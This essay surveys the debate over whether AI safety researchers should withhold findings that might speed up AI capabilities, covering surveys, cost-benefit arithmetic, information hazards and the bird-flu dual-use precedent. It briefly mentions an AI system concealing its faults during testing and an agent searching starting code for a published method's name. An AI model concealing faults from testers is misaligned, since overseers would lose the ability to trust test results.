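# Disagreement over withholding safety research to avoid advancing AI capabilities

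## Two research cultures and what they disagree about

AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to keep powerful ones from causing serious harm. Much of this work consists of finding out how the systems function, which can also help people build more powerful ones. Safety researchers disagree about whether to publish what they learn. Some keep certain findings private or share them only with trusted colleagues, because they fear that publishing them would speed the arrival of AI that nobody yet knows how to control. Others publish by default and think that secrecy harms safety research more than openness does.

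The choice of whether to publish often comes up over a small finding. Suppose a researcher works out how a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, repeats a name that appeared several pages earlier. One set of internal components finds the earlier occurrence, and another copies whatever came next. The finding might help an auditor tell where a model's answer came from, but it might also show an engineer how to build the mechanism into a cheaper model. The researcher can post a paper with the code, write a memo for a dozen people, or leave the result in a notebook. If the researcher posts a paper, strangers can find the mistakes and build on the work, but the result can't be made private again. A memo gets a few good readers, who may or may not keep it to themselves. A result left in a notebook helps no engineer, but another safety researcher may spend a year finding it again.

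Something close to this has happened. A team of machine learning researchers drew on what others had learned about this kind of copying to design H3, an alternative language model architecture. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that safety researchers on Twitter saw H3 as a capabilities advance that came out of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these models. Their concern was one reason for a later post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* The commenter thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

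An AI system's *capabilities* are what it can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. *Capabilities spillover*, which many forum posts call a capabilities externality, is the unintended help that safety research gives to people making AI more powerful. *Timelines* are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a given level, such as being able to replace the best human researchers. Timelines matter here because people who worry about spillover usually worry that it will leave less time to prepare. Someone who expects AI to reach that level in two years will mind losing a month of preparation more than someone who expects it in fifty.

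### The habit of publishing

Machine learning took its publishing habits from academic science, where the ideal is that scientists share their findings openly. The sociologist Robert Merton described this ideal as communalism in 1942. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes how AI researchers made it routine. They compare their systems on public benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and release code and data. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has a reproducibility programme in which authors supply the details another team would need to check their results.

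Papers usually appear first on arXiv, a free online repository without peer review. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used arXiv to build a list of AI researchers to survey. They collected 43,325 articles submitted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The articles had 165,226 different authors.

This comes partly from idealism and partly from career incentives. Stelmakh (2020) notes in *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* that publications in top venues often have a significant effect on researchers' careers. That year ICML, another of the main conferences, received 4,990 submissions. Authors who wait for anonymous review to finish before posting their work lose readers and publicity in the meantime. A young researcher who withholds a good result for safety's sake has no publication from it to show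 a hiring committee, and may see someone else post the same result a month later.

Still, there are serious arguments for open publication that have nothing to do with researchers' careers. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) gives two broad motives for machine learning's strong norms of openness: everyone should share in the benefits of research, and science moves faster when researchers can criticise and extend one another's work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) adds an argument that bears directly on safety. Open publication gives outsiders some view of the projects under way inside AI laboratories, and without it they would struggle to hold the laboratories to account.

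Machine learning was never wholly open either. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI, researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so for reasons of intellectual property, for instance to stop a rival from scooping their next paper. The report raised delaying or withholding some findings for security reasons only as a question for research, and it also stressed the case for openness. A conventionally trained researcher, who came through a machine learning degree, an academic group or an industry laboratory, would thus have known secrecy mainly as a commercial practice and been unfamiliar with the idea of it as a moral duty.

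### The habit of caution

The cautious default comes instead from the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, using evidence and arithmetic where possible. Rationalists are a largely online community of people who want to reason better. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the formation of the modern rationalist community to between 2006 and 2009, when the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong began and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the long series of essays known as the Sequences. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In its early years, MIRI launched a programming-language project to help create superhuman AI. Its staff later became much more worried about such a system than eager to have one soon, and many effective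 altruists came to share that worry.

People with this outlook tend to judge disclosure, like any other act, by its consequences. They consider both how likely a result is to help the wrong project and how much damage that could do. If the damage could include human extinction, even a small chance matters a great deal. They called the problem an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information. Effective altruists who worked on pandemics already shared much of their strategy in private conversations. Similarly, the working rule for AI was to show an idea to a few trusted people and publish it if they saw no danger.

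MIRI went further and made non-disclosure its default in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and its decision as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous AI research. Most of the community never went so far. Users of LessWrong, a public website, have argued there at length about what they should not say publicly.

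*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), a blog post by Beren Millidge, describes the norm from the inside, using the community's short form of "information hazard". In organisations that took the norm seriously, Millidge writes, people reported potentially dangerous ideas to a manager, who judged how dangerous they were, and more senior people had access to more of the sensitive material. Sometimes people hesitated even to share papers that anyone could download from arXiv. Millidge also noticed that people could gain standing by saying they had an idea too dangerous to share. This implied that they had a powerful idea and were acting responsibly, and nobody could check whether the idea was powerful.

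Machine learning rewards researchers who publish, and by this account the safety community gave some credit to those who held back. Because of these incentives, the strength of either habit may not be good evidence that the people who follow it have thought through whether to publish.

Researchers who worry about catastrophe can also favour openness. Navaie starts from premises that any MIRI researcher would recognise: some failures of advanced AI would be irreversible, even a small probability of them matters enormously, and a system might conceal its faults during testing. Navaie largely reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that because a false assurance of safety could be fatal, outsiders must be able to attack the evidence for it, and safety researchers owe more openness about their methods than other people in AI do. In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment (the problem of making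 an AI system's goals and behaviour compatible with human values), Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, and only one that met the study's standard for transparency. One person coded only ten papers, so the percentages mean little, but finding none would be surprising if outside checking were routine in the field. Navaie's proposed code still allows withholding, with graded levels of disclosure and a procedure for judging information hazards, but it expects those who withhold to justify doing so.

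### What surveys of researchers have found

The most direct evidence of machine learning researchers' views on caution is a survey, published in 2021, of 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Strong majorities thought that machine learning institutions should review research for potential harms before publication and that safety research should have priority.

Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, found near-unanimous support for reviewing research before publication in a much smaller and more select group. (They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and 51 responded in April and May 2023. One of the 50 statements was: "Before publishing research,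 AGI labs should conduct an internal review to assess potential harms." Ninety-eight per cent, or all but one of the 51, somewhat or strongly agreed. The average response was 1.7 on a scale from −2 to 2.

Respondents who want papers reviewed before publication may not support withholding them, and the statement doesn't specify what reviewers should do if they find a problem. Respondents also endorsed nearly every statement on the list, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the high agreement. The researchers chose experts with a record in AGI safety and governance, so the survey is weak evidence of what most people who write conference papers think.

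A deeper mismatch concerns what counts as a harm. Schuett and colleagues give the example of research on AI for drug discovery, which someone could use to design chemical or biological weapons. Most of the machine learning literature on cautious publication deals with this sort of misuse, in which an identifiable bad actor uses a finding to do harm. Spillover can happen without a bad actor. An engineer who reads the paper on copying and builds a cheaper model has done nothing that the profession would call misuse, and the profession may even reward the work. A researcher could therefore consistently support review for chemical weapons and find the idea of hiding an interpretability result absurd.

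Later surveys have been larger but have mostly covered risk rather than publication. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors from their arXiv list and received 4,260 usable responses. When asked to name their greatest worry about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% gave answers about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or at least matched its risks.

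The result supports the view that most people in the field do not worry much about extinction and so are unlikely to withhold papers because of it. But the survey asked only about each person's greatest worry, so it did not record their second or third. Fewer than one in twenty of those invited gave a usable answer, and the answers are now more than two years old. Another survey, by Bao and colleagues, suggests that the rest of the field has considerable concerns about AI. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, it found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about double the share who were simply positive.

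Rao and colleagues' *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. It concerns peer review of papers that researchers have already decided to submit, so it cannot show what they would do with a result they thought dangerous.

### Does background predict opinion?

None of the surveys above properly tests whether researchers' route into the field predicts their views on withholding research, though people in the debate often talk as if it does. They expect community-recruited researchers, who came to AI safety through effective altruist or rationalist groups, forums and programmes, to favour caution, and conventionally trained researchers to favour publication. A proper test would need a sample of both groups, a record of how each person entered the field, and a question about withholding a *safety*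 result because it might advance capabilities. A 2024 survey of alignment researchers comes nearer to asking the right question, but it can't compare the two groups because it leaves out mainstream machine learning researchers.

Schuett and colleagues provide the closest thing to a comparison, because they sorted their respondents by employer. People at AI companies agreed with the 50 statements somewhat more than academics did, with an average of 1.54 against 1.16, and people in civil society fell between the two at 1.36. The groups did not differ significantly on any single statement, including the one on pre-publication review, but with 25 respondents from companies and 13 from each of the other groups, the survey could have detected only a large difference. Employer is also a poor proxy for background, since an AI company may employ a former forum moderator and a former professor on the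 same team.

Individuals do not fit the stereotype very well. Thirty-three panel members agreed to be named, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company whose business is hosting openly shared models; and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism. Individual answers are anonymous, but only one person on the whole panel failed to endorse pre-publication review, so at least three of these four must have endorsed it. This is a modest departure from the stereotype, because endorsing review does not imply support for secrecy.

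Neel Nanda came to interpretability through effective altruism and became one of the field's best-known advocates. In a statement for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Nanda was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis" and thought that newcomers worried far too much about spillover, but added that researchers should still ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities. In the same post, Nate Soares of MIRI wished for a large interpretability community whose members would share results freely with each other and with nobody else. Nanda and Soares come from the same movement and both think the work matters, but they disagree about as widely as people in that movement and people in universities do.

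Millidge entered the alignment community with a doctorate in machine learning and neuroscience and was at first "pretty sold" on keeping dangerous ideas secret, but turned against the practice after seeing it at work. Millidge still writes that someone who stumbled on a technique that made training a hundred times faster should in general keep quiet about it. Some people at the leading AI companies also took an early interest in caution. OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. When MIRI made its research private by default in 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

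These anecdotes show that neither route into the field determines a person's view on withholding research. They cannot establish how often the stereotype holds, and it may hold fairly often. People who write blog posts about publication norms or answer a request for their opinion are not a representative sample, and those who changed sides are more memorable than those who did not.

If research culture does affect researchers' positions on withholding work, it probably does so through their beliefs. The effective altruist and rationalist groups recruited people largely through the argument that advanced AI might kill everyone, whereas machine learning departments admit students for other reasons. Their members therefore probably differ, on average, in their views on extinction, timelines and how much a single paper can matter, which would lead to different publication habits. *The tension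 between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) traces positions in the related dispute over misuse to people's beliefs and values. This explanation also fits Nanda and Soares, who belong to the same movement but disagree about what interpretability results will do once other people have them. Knowing where a researcher trained probably helps predict their position, but asking what they expect a paper to change should help much more.

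### Publishing a finding and releasing a model

Newspapers and legislators usually use "open" AI in a different sense, to mean open-weight models, whose developers let the public download the weights. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that releasing the weights helps outside researchers study the model and find its flaws, but that the developer can no longer monitor how people use it, recall the copies or make sure that they all receive a safety fix.

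Like released weights, a published paper cannot be recalled, but weights give a user a working system, whereas the paper on copying gives a reader an idea. The reader would still need engineers, data and a great deal of computing power to turn it into a better model. A person can therefore hold any combination of views on releasing weights and publishing research. Schuett and colleagues' panel partly illustrates this. No respondent disagreed that AI companies should publish their strategies for making systems safe, while 14% disagreed that companies should refrain from open-sourcing powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) favours a balance of open-weight and proprietary models, and separately argues for open research, evaluations and reporting on how developers manage the risks.

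According to the *International AI Safety Report*, broad agreement has emerged that the risk of releasing a model's weights should be judged by how much the release adds to what people could already do with closed models and other technologies. For a researcher deciding whether to publish a paper, the equivalent question is how much sooner anyone would build a more powerful system with the paper than without it.

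## The argument that publishing safety research can do net harm

Against any time lost, a safety researcher deciding whether to publish has to weigh how much the paper would help other people working on safety. The case for withholding is that, for some findings, the lost time does more harm than the help does good. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Making powerful AI safe takes time, so if it arrives earlier, people will have done less of the work.
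2. The safety finding would also help people make AI more powerful.
3. Those people would notice the finding and use it.
4. They would not soon have found it anyway.
5. The safety work lost to the earlier arrival is worth more than the safety work gained by publishing.

If all five premises hold for a finding, publishing it does net harm. Findings differ in whether they help capabilities, get used and would have been discovered anyway, so a researcher can accept the argument for one paper and reject it for another.

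Suppose, as a made-up example, that safety research produces 1 unit of useful work a month until dangerously powerful AI arrives. Publishing a finding lets other safety researchers do 3 extra units of work before then, but it also makes that AI arrive sooner. If it arrives one month sooner, the field loses 1 unit of work, so publishing produces a net gain of 2. If it arrives four months sooner, the field loses 4 units, so publishing produces a net loss of 1. The break-even point is three months, which is the safety gain divided by the monthly rate of safety work.

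### Time and the order of technologies

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safety progress takes time, and that people who lack the time to make the next generation of AI safe before they build it will fail. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that handing alignment research to AI systems would help a lot, because human researchers are scarce and slow. But those systems would need time as well.

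One objection is that safety researchers may need powerful AI to learn how to make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise and answer this objection in *Against racing to AGI*. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong models to study, and those models can also do some of the research. If safety progress depends on the most advanced AI, slowing AI down also slows safety work.

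They answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Researchers have therefore done less safety work by the time AI reaches each level of capability, even if all of that work requires the best models of the day.

The arithmetic depends on a lasting change of pace, but a single paper may shorten only one stage. If next year's models arrive a month sooner, safety researchers lose a month of work with today's models, which may not be worth much. They may lose a great deal more if the month comes off the last stage before AI becomes dangerous. If that final month were worth 4 units in the example, bringing the deadline a month nearer would cause a net loss of 1 instead of a net gain of 2. Some preparation also depends little on the quality of the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out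 that legislation and international agreements take time, and that better machine learning can't speed them up at will.

The underlying idea is differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Slowing AI down is therefore not a goal in itself. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for responsible innovation. Some technologies reduce the risks of others or offer a safer substitute, as low-emission technologies do, so people can lower the total risk by changing which arrives first. Sandbrink and colleagues think that research funders and regulators could use the principle, and that it may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

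A paper that speeds up capabilities may still be worth publishing if it brings the protection forward by more than it brings forward the danger, so the principle does not by itself favour withholding.

Some people would not count the earlier arrival of superintelligent AI as a loss. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, notes that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive, and expects superintelligent AI to save many of them, has a reason to want it sooner. Superintelligent AI might also prevent other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war. Bostrom accepts that faster progress may reduce the chance that anyone works out how to control such a system in time, but considers this effect relatively weak because slightly more openness would change the speed of AI progress only modestly.

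### Helping capabilities by accident

Bostrom considers openness about code, science, goals and safety techniques separately. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it does not spill over too much into the other areas, and the argument for withholding safety research starts from that exception.

In a LessWrong discussion about publishing interpretability research, one commenter doubted that such work often advances capabilities. The commenter argued that many people are already trying to get more out of the standard training methods and finding it hard, so someone who isn't trying probably won't do it by accident. The commenter accepted that physicists might withhold a specific result that could lead to a bomb, but saw no point in withholding physics in general out of a vague concern that someone might use it to build one.

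Others can point to two counterexamples from the discussion. Some scientists who studied nuclear fission were not working on weapons. Deep learning researchers had told one participant that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had influenced them, although Gwern did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities.

Most safety papers probably do little for capabilities, but that is a poor guide to the results researchers consider withholding, which already look useful to an engineer. Some researchers also doubt that anyone can gain insight into safety without gaining insight into capabilities.

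### Who reads the paper

A finding that could help capabilities does no damage if nobody working on capabilities reads it. Researchers post far more AI papers than any engineer could read. Even an engineer who reads the right paper may struggle to get the method working and give up.

Published research also reaches language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text that includes it. A test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives some idea of what difference this makes. The research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published.

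That technique, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), lets a model learn from detailed feedback on its own mistakes. In the method described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program it wrote. The same model then uses the feedback to recalculate how likely it would be to choose each word or symbol in its attempt. Where the likelihood drops, the attempt probably went wrong, so training can correct that step instead of marking the whole attempt as a failure.

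Epoch first tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics chip) and no internet access. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% once Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training.

Epoch then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, and it also searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Neither model fully solved the task.

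Knowing the published method seems to have helped Astra at least, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. But Astra was a newer model than Sol and might have outperformed it even without having seen the paper. Comparing one model with and without the paper would be a cleaner test. When Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text, the model still fell short of the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does having them, which supports the objection that a paper can reach capabilities researchers without helping them much.

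In one experiment, Prime Intellect, an AI company, cut its research agents off from the internet. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked resembled ones already in the literature. If AI agents rely this heavily on published work, they could bring a technique from a safety paper into a capabilities project whose human staff have never heard of it.

However, SDPO is an awkward stand-in for a safety finding because its inventors presented it as a better way to train models, which is what Epoch asked for. Nobody had to notice that a paper on another subject might be useful.

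### Rediscovery

If a capabilities team would have made the same discovery next month, a safety researcher who withholds it delays the team by a month at most. The harm from publishing should therefore be discounted for the chance that the finding would have come out anyway. This may be the most natural objection to withholding, but people can easily discount the harm from publishing without also discounting the benefit.

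In the version of the example where publishing brings the deadline four months nearer, suppose there is a 75% chance that someone else would publish the same result almost immediately. The expected loss from publishing then falls from four months to one. The expected safety gain also falls by three quarters, from 3 units to 0.75, because the other person's paper would have helped safety researchers just as much. Comparing the reduced loss with the full 3 units would wrongly put publishing 2 units ahead. Since the gain and the loss shrink by the same proportion, the decision matters less, but withholding is still better, by 0.25 units instead of 1.

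Whether publishing does net harm can depend on how likely each group is to get the result without publication. Suppose capabilities researchers have a 75% chance of finding it themselves and keeping it private, while safety researchers have only a 25% chance of getting it. Publishing then adds 2.25 expected units of safety work and does 1 unit of expected harm, a net gain of 1.25. Now suppose the author has already shown the result to most of the safety researchers who could use it, so that 75% of the benefit would come without publication, while capabilities researchers have only a 25% chance of finding it. Publishing then adds 0.75 units and does 3 units of expected harm, a net loss of 2.25.

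In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model around this difference. It covers the decision to release or withhold the weights of an AI model that could help both attackers and defenders, for instance in computer security. Withholding the weights delays only those who can't build or steal something comparable, or download a competitor's. If well-funded attackers find a substitute sooner than scattered defenders do, withholding can delay the defenders more.

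Commey assumes that each group acquires a substitute for an unreleased model at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The illustrative starting rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and release adds to the group's capability at that date only in that case. After one year the chance is about 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so releasing a model that is equally useful to both adds more to the defenders' expected capability. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the one-year chances are 82% and 22%, and release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'.

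This comparison does not settle whether to release the weights, because release also helps casual wrongdoers who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey includes these drawbacks and the benefits of wider access in a fuller model of four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by general release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. The figure for controlled access ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions vary. Commey chose the ranges for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so the percentages are not the odds that a policy is right.

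The rates formalise the question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* of whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, so there is good reason to apply the same reasoning to papers. For capabilities spillover, the faster group might be a large company's capabilities team and the slower one a few safety researchers at a university. If the company would find the result within months and the university researchers would need years, keeping it private mostly delays safety work.

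A memo to trusted colleagues resembles Commey's early access for defenders. The memo gives colleagues a useful head start only if they turn the result into working protection before others find it. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes eight times as fast as defenders deploy protection, and a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

The analogy is weaker for harm. In Commey's model, help for defenders can offset help for attackers. Capabilities researchers' progress harms safety research by leaving less time for it, not by attacking anyone. Commey also treats access as all or nothing and assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. But part of a research idea is often useful, and a single conference talk can lead both groups to the same substitute.

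### Weighing the loss against the gain

Publishing a finding might be right even if it would help capabilities researchers, they would use it and they would not otherwise have it, because safety research could gain more. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion observed that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, and argued that publishing is therefore very good for relative progress. A commenter on the other side thought that improving AI was easier than understanding it, and that capabilities attracted far more people and attention. If so, capabilities research may gain more than safety research from the same publication.

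Two participants also disagreed about the size of the effect. One guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and that this could change the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how likely one thinks extinction is. The other held that almost no individual has a substantial effect on capabilities, and doubted that even Gwern explained more than 1% of the variation in progress, and probably not even 0.1%.

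Both could be right, because a norm covers many researchers, who may each have very little influence but a good deal together. The participant who played down individual researchers' influence granted that publication norms could substantially affect capabilities, but expected them to affect interpretability substantially too, and thought that the proposed norms would on balance increase the risk of extinction.

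The 10% figure was only a guess, but even an exact figure would not settle whether withholding helps, because withholding may also slow safety research. If dangerous AI is 60 months away and a norm of withholding slows capabilities research by 10%, the wait grows to nearly 67 months. If the norm also slows safety research by 10%, from 1 unit a month to 0.9, the safety research completed in that time is 60 units, the same as without the norm. On these assumptions, withholding helps only if it slows safety research by a smaller proportion than it slows capabilities research.

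Bostrom gives a reason to fear that secrecy would slow safety research more than capabilities research. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their system can do but less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders could correct them if they could see the work.

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it would make the race between developers closer. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months after finishing a system to build and test its controls. A leader that is far ahead can take that time, but in a close race it might be overtaken by a less careful developer. Bostrom thought results published long before this stage might do little harm, because they would have spread by then anyway.

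That is less reassuring now. Commey reports tests from July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Release dates are an imperfect measure of a lead, since companies may have stronger unreleased models, but a six-month pause could use up much of a lead that short.

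Carlsmith adds that governments would find it harder to restrain progress in algorithms than access to computing power, because research is harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable AI with any chips that a slowdown fails to control. A paper that helps rivals catch up, or makes those chips more useful, can therefore do harm even if it doesn't speed up the leader's next system.

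## Information hazards and dual-use research of concern

A researcher who suspects that a finding would do net harm has to decide whom to consult, what counts as a danger and how sure to be before withholding anything. People working on AI have borrowed two frameworks for these decisions. Effective altruists and rationalists usually use the concept of information hazards, which comes from philosophy. Governments use the category of dual-use research of concern, which US officials developed for experiments on dangerous pathogens. The two frameworks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same paper, mainly because officials designed the second around deliberate misuse.

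### Information hazards

Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* introduced the term, which covers both harm that true information causes directly and harm that it enables someone to cause. The paper classifies these hazards partly by how the information is conveyed, and four of its types matter for research.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Someone who learns that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb still can't build one, but knows what to work on. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have found. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A template hazard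 comes from an example that people can copy, which may convey more than a description would. In AI, working code is perhaps the nearest equivalent to such an example.

A researcher can use these distinctions to decide what to leave out. Removing the code and exact settings from a paper reduces the data and template hazards, but does little if the idea itself is dangerous. Announcing that the details are too dangerous to publish may also draw attention to them.

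Bostrom also sorts hazards by the kind of harm they do. One kind, the development hazard, resembles capabilities spillover. It arises when progress in some field gives people more technological or economic power, which can turn out badly even if nobody intends harm. But Bostrom suggests that the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it, because information brings large benefits and ignorance has its own dangers, and he does not conclude that people should generally suppress hazardous information.

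Forum users often say "infohazard" for information that harms the person who learns it, as a spoiler does. Some therefore use "exfohazard" for information that harms other people. A recipe for a virus would mostly harm people who never read it, as would a paper that brought dangerous AI closer.

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake called for people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI altogether. Leake wanted trusted alignment researchers to share such things only among themselves, and wanted LessWrong to teach people to reason better, in the hope that more of them would see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea. Leake thinks that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are attempting the latter. Leake therefore expects almost any published insight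 to help those people more than it helps alignment researchers. Leake also suspects that alignment researchers need outside ideas less, because the clear thinking that led them to alignment helps them solve problems themselves.

Leake's post responds to the objection that an idea is already public by arguing that being public is a matter of degree, and that repeating an idea can still bring it to the notice of someone who would use it, a risk also called an attention hazard. Leake also considers how anyone would solve alignment if nobody published, and replies that it would be harder but not impossible, and still better than the present situation, because alignment needs more work that researchers can only do in sequence. Leake knew of no system for sharing research privately and advised people to keep their results to themselves in the meantime.

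Leake also argues that a small effect is no excuse, since what matters is whether publishing helps alignment more than capabilities. But researchers have to estimate both gains to know which is larger, and when both are tiny, the estimates may be too rough to tell. The point about resources is also partly an argument against withholding, since the side with far more people will often rediscover a result sooner.

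### Dual-use research of concern

Knowledge is dual-use in the broad sense if people can apply it to both good and harmful ends, which is true of most biology and nearly all AI. The words "of concern" narrow the category. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that scientists review "experiments of concern" in the life sciences before conducting them, and a government advisory board later helped turn the idea into a formal category. The 2012 US policy reserved the label for life sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a large scale. Reviewers had to reasonably expect such results based on current knowledge, and a remote possibility of misuse was not enough.

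The 2012 policy listed 15 pathogens and toxins and, separately, seven experimental effects, such as making a germ spread more easily. It required an assessment only for projects that involved at least one item from each list.

A dispute over bird flu research had hastened the policy. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health funded both. Fouchier's team introduced mutations into the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread between animals in separate cages. Kawaoka's team put a mutated gene from H5N1 into the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic, producing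 a hybrid that also spread through the air.

Fouchier described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That autumn US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals waited while the government looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

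In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. The pause eventually lasted about a year. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, a group made up largely of flu specialists favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Full publication would let countries that monitored bird flu look for the dangerous mutations in wild strains. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information, including a clarification that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed a Dutch export licence, which arrived in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in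 June.

The US government issued its dual-use policy during the board's March meeting. By then the experiments were finished and a conference audience had heard about the main result, so reviewers could withhold data but could not keep the idea secret. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to share the full papers selectively, so they were left with full publication or something close to suppression. The 12 to 6 vote shows how much experts can disagree even when they are reviewing the same manuscript and considering a fairly specific harm.

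### What replaced the policy

A US policy of 20 July 2026 replaced the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, the lawyer Baer (2026) explains that the ban covers research that has, seeks or runs a substantial risk of having one of several listed effects on a biological agent, and that could also have significant negative consequences for society. The effects include making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one.

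Research that might have such an effect can still get federal money, but only after several rounds of review. According to Baer, the lead scientist classifies the project in writing, a committee at the institution helps weigh its risks and benefits, and the funding agency checks the classification. A single independent body for the whole government must then confirm, normally within 90 days, that the project falls outside the ban. The deadlines for setting up this body and issuing guidance fell in October and November 2026, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

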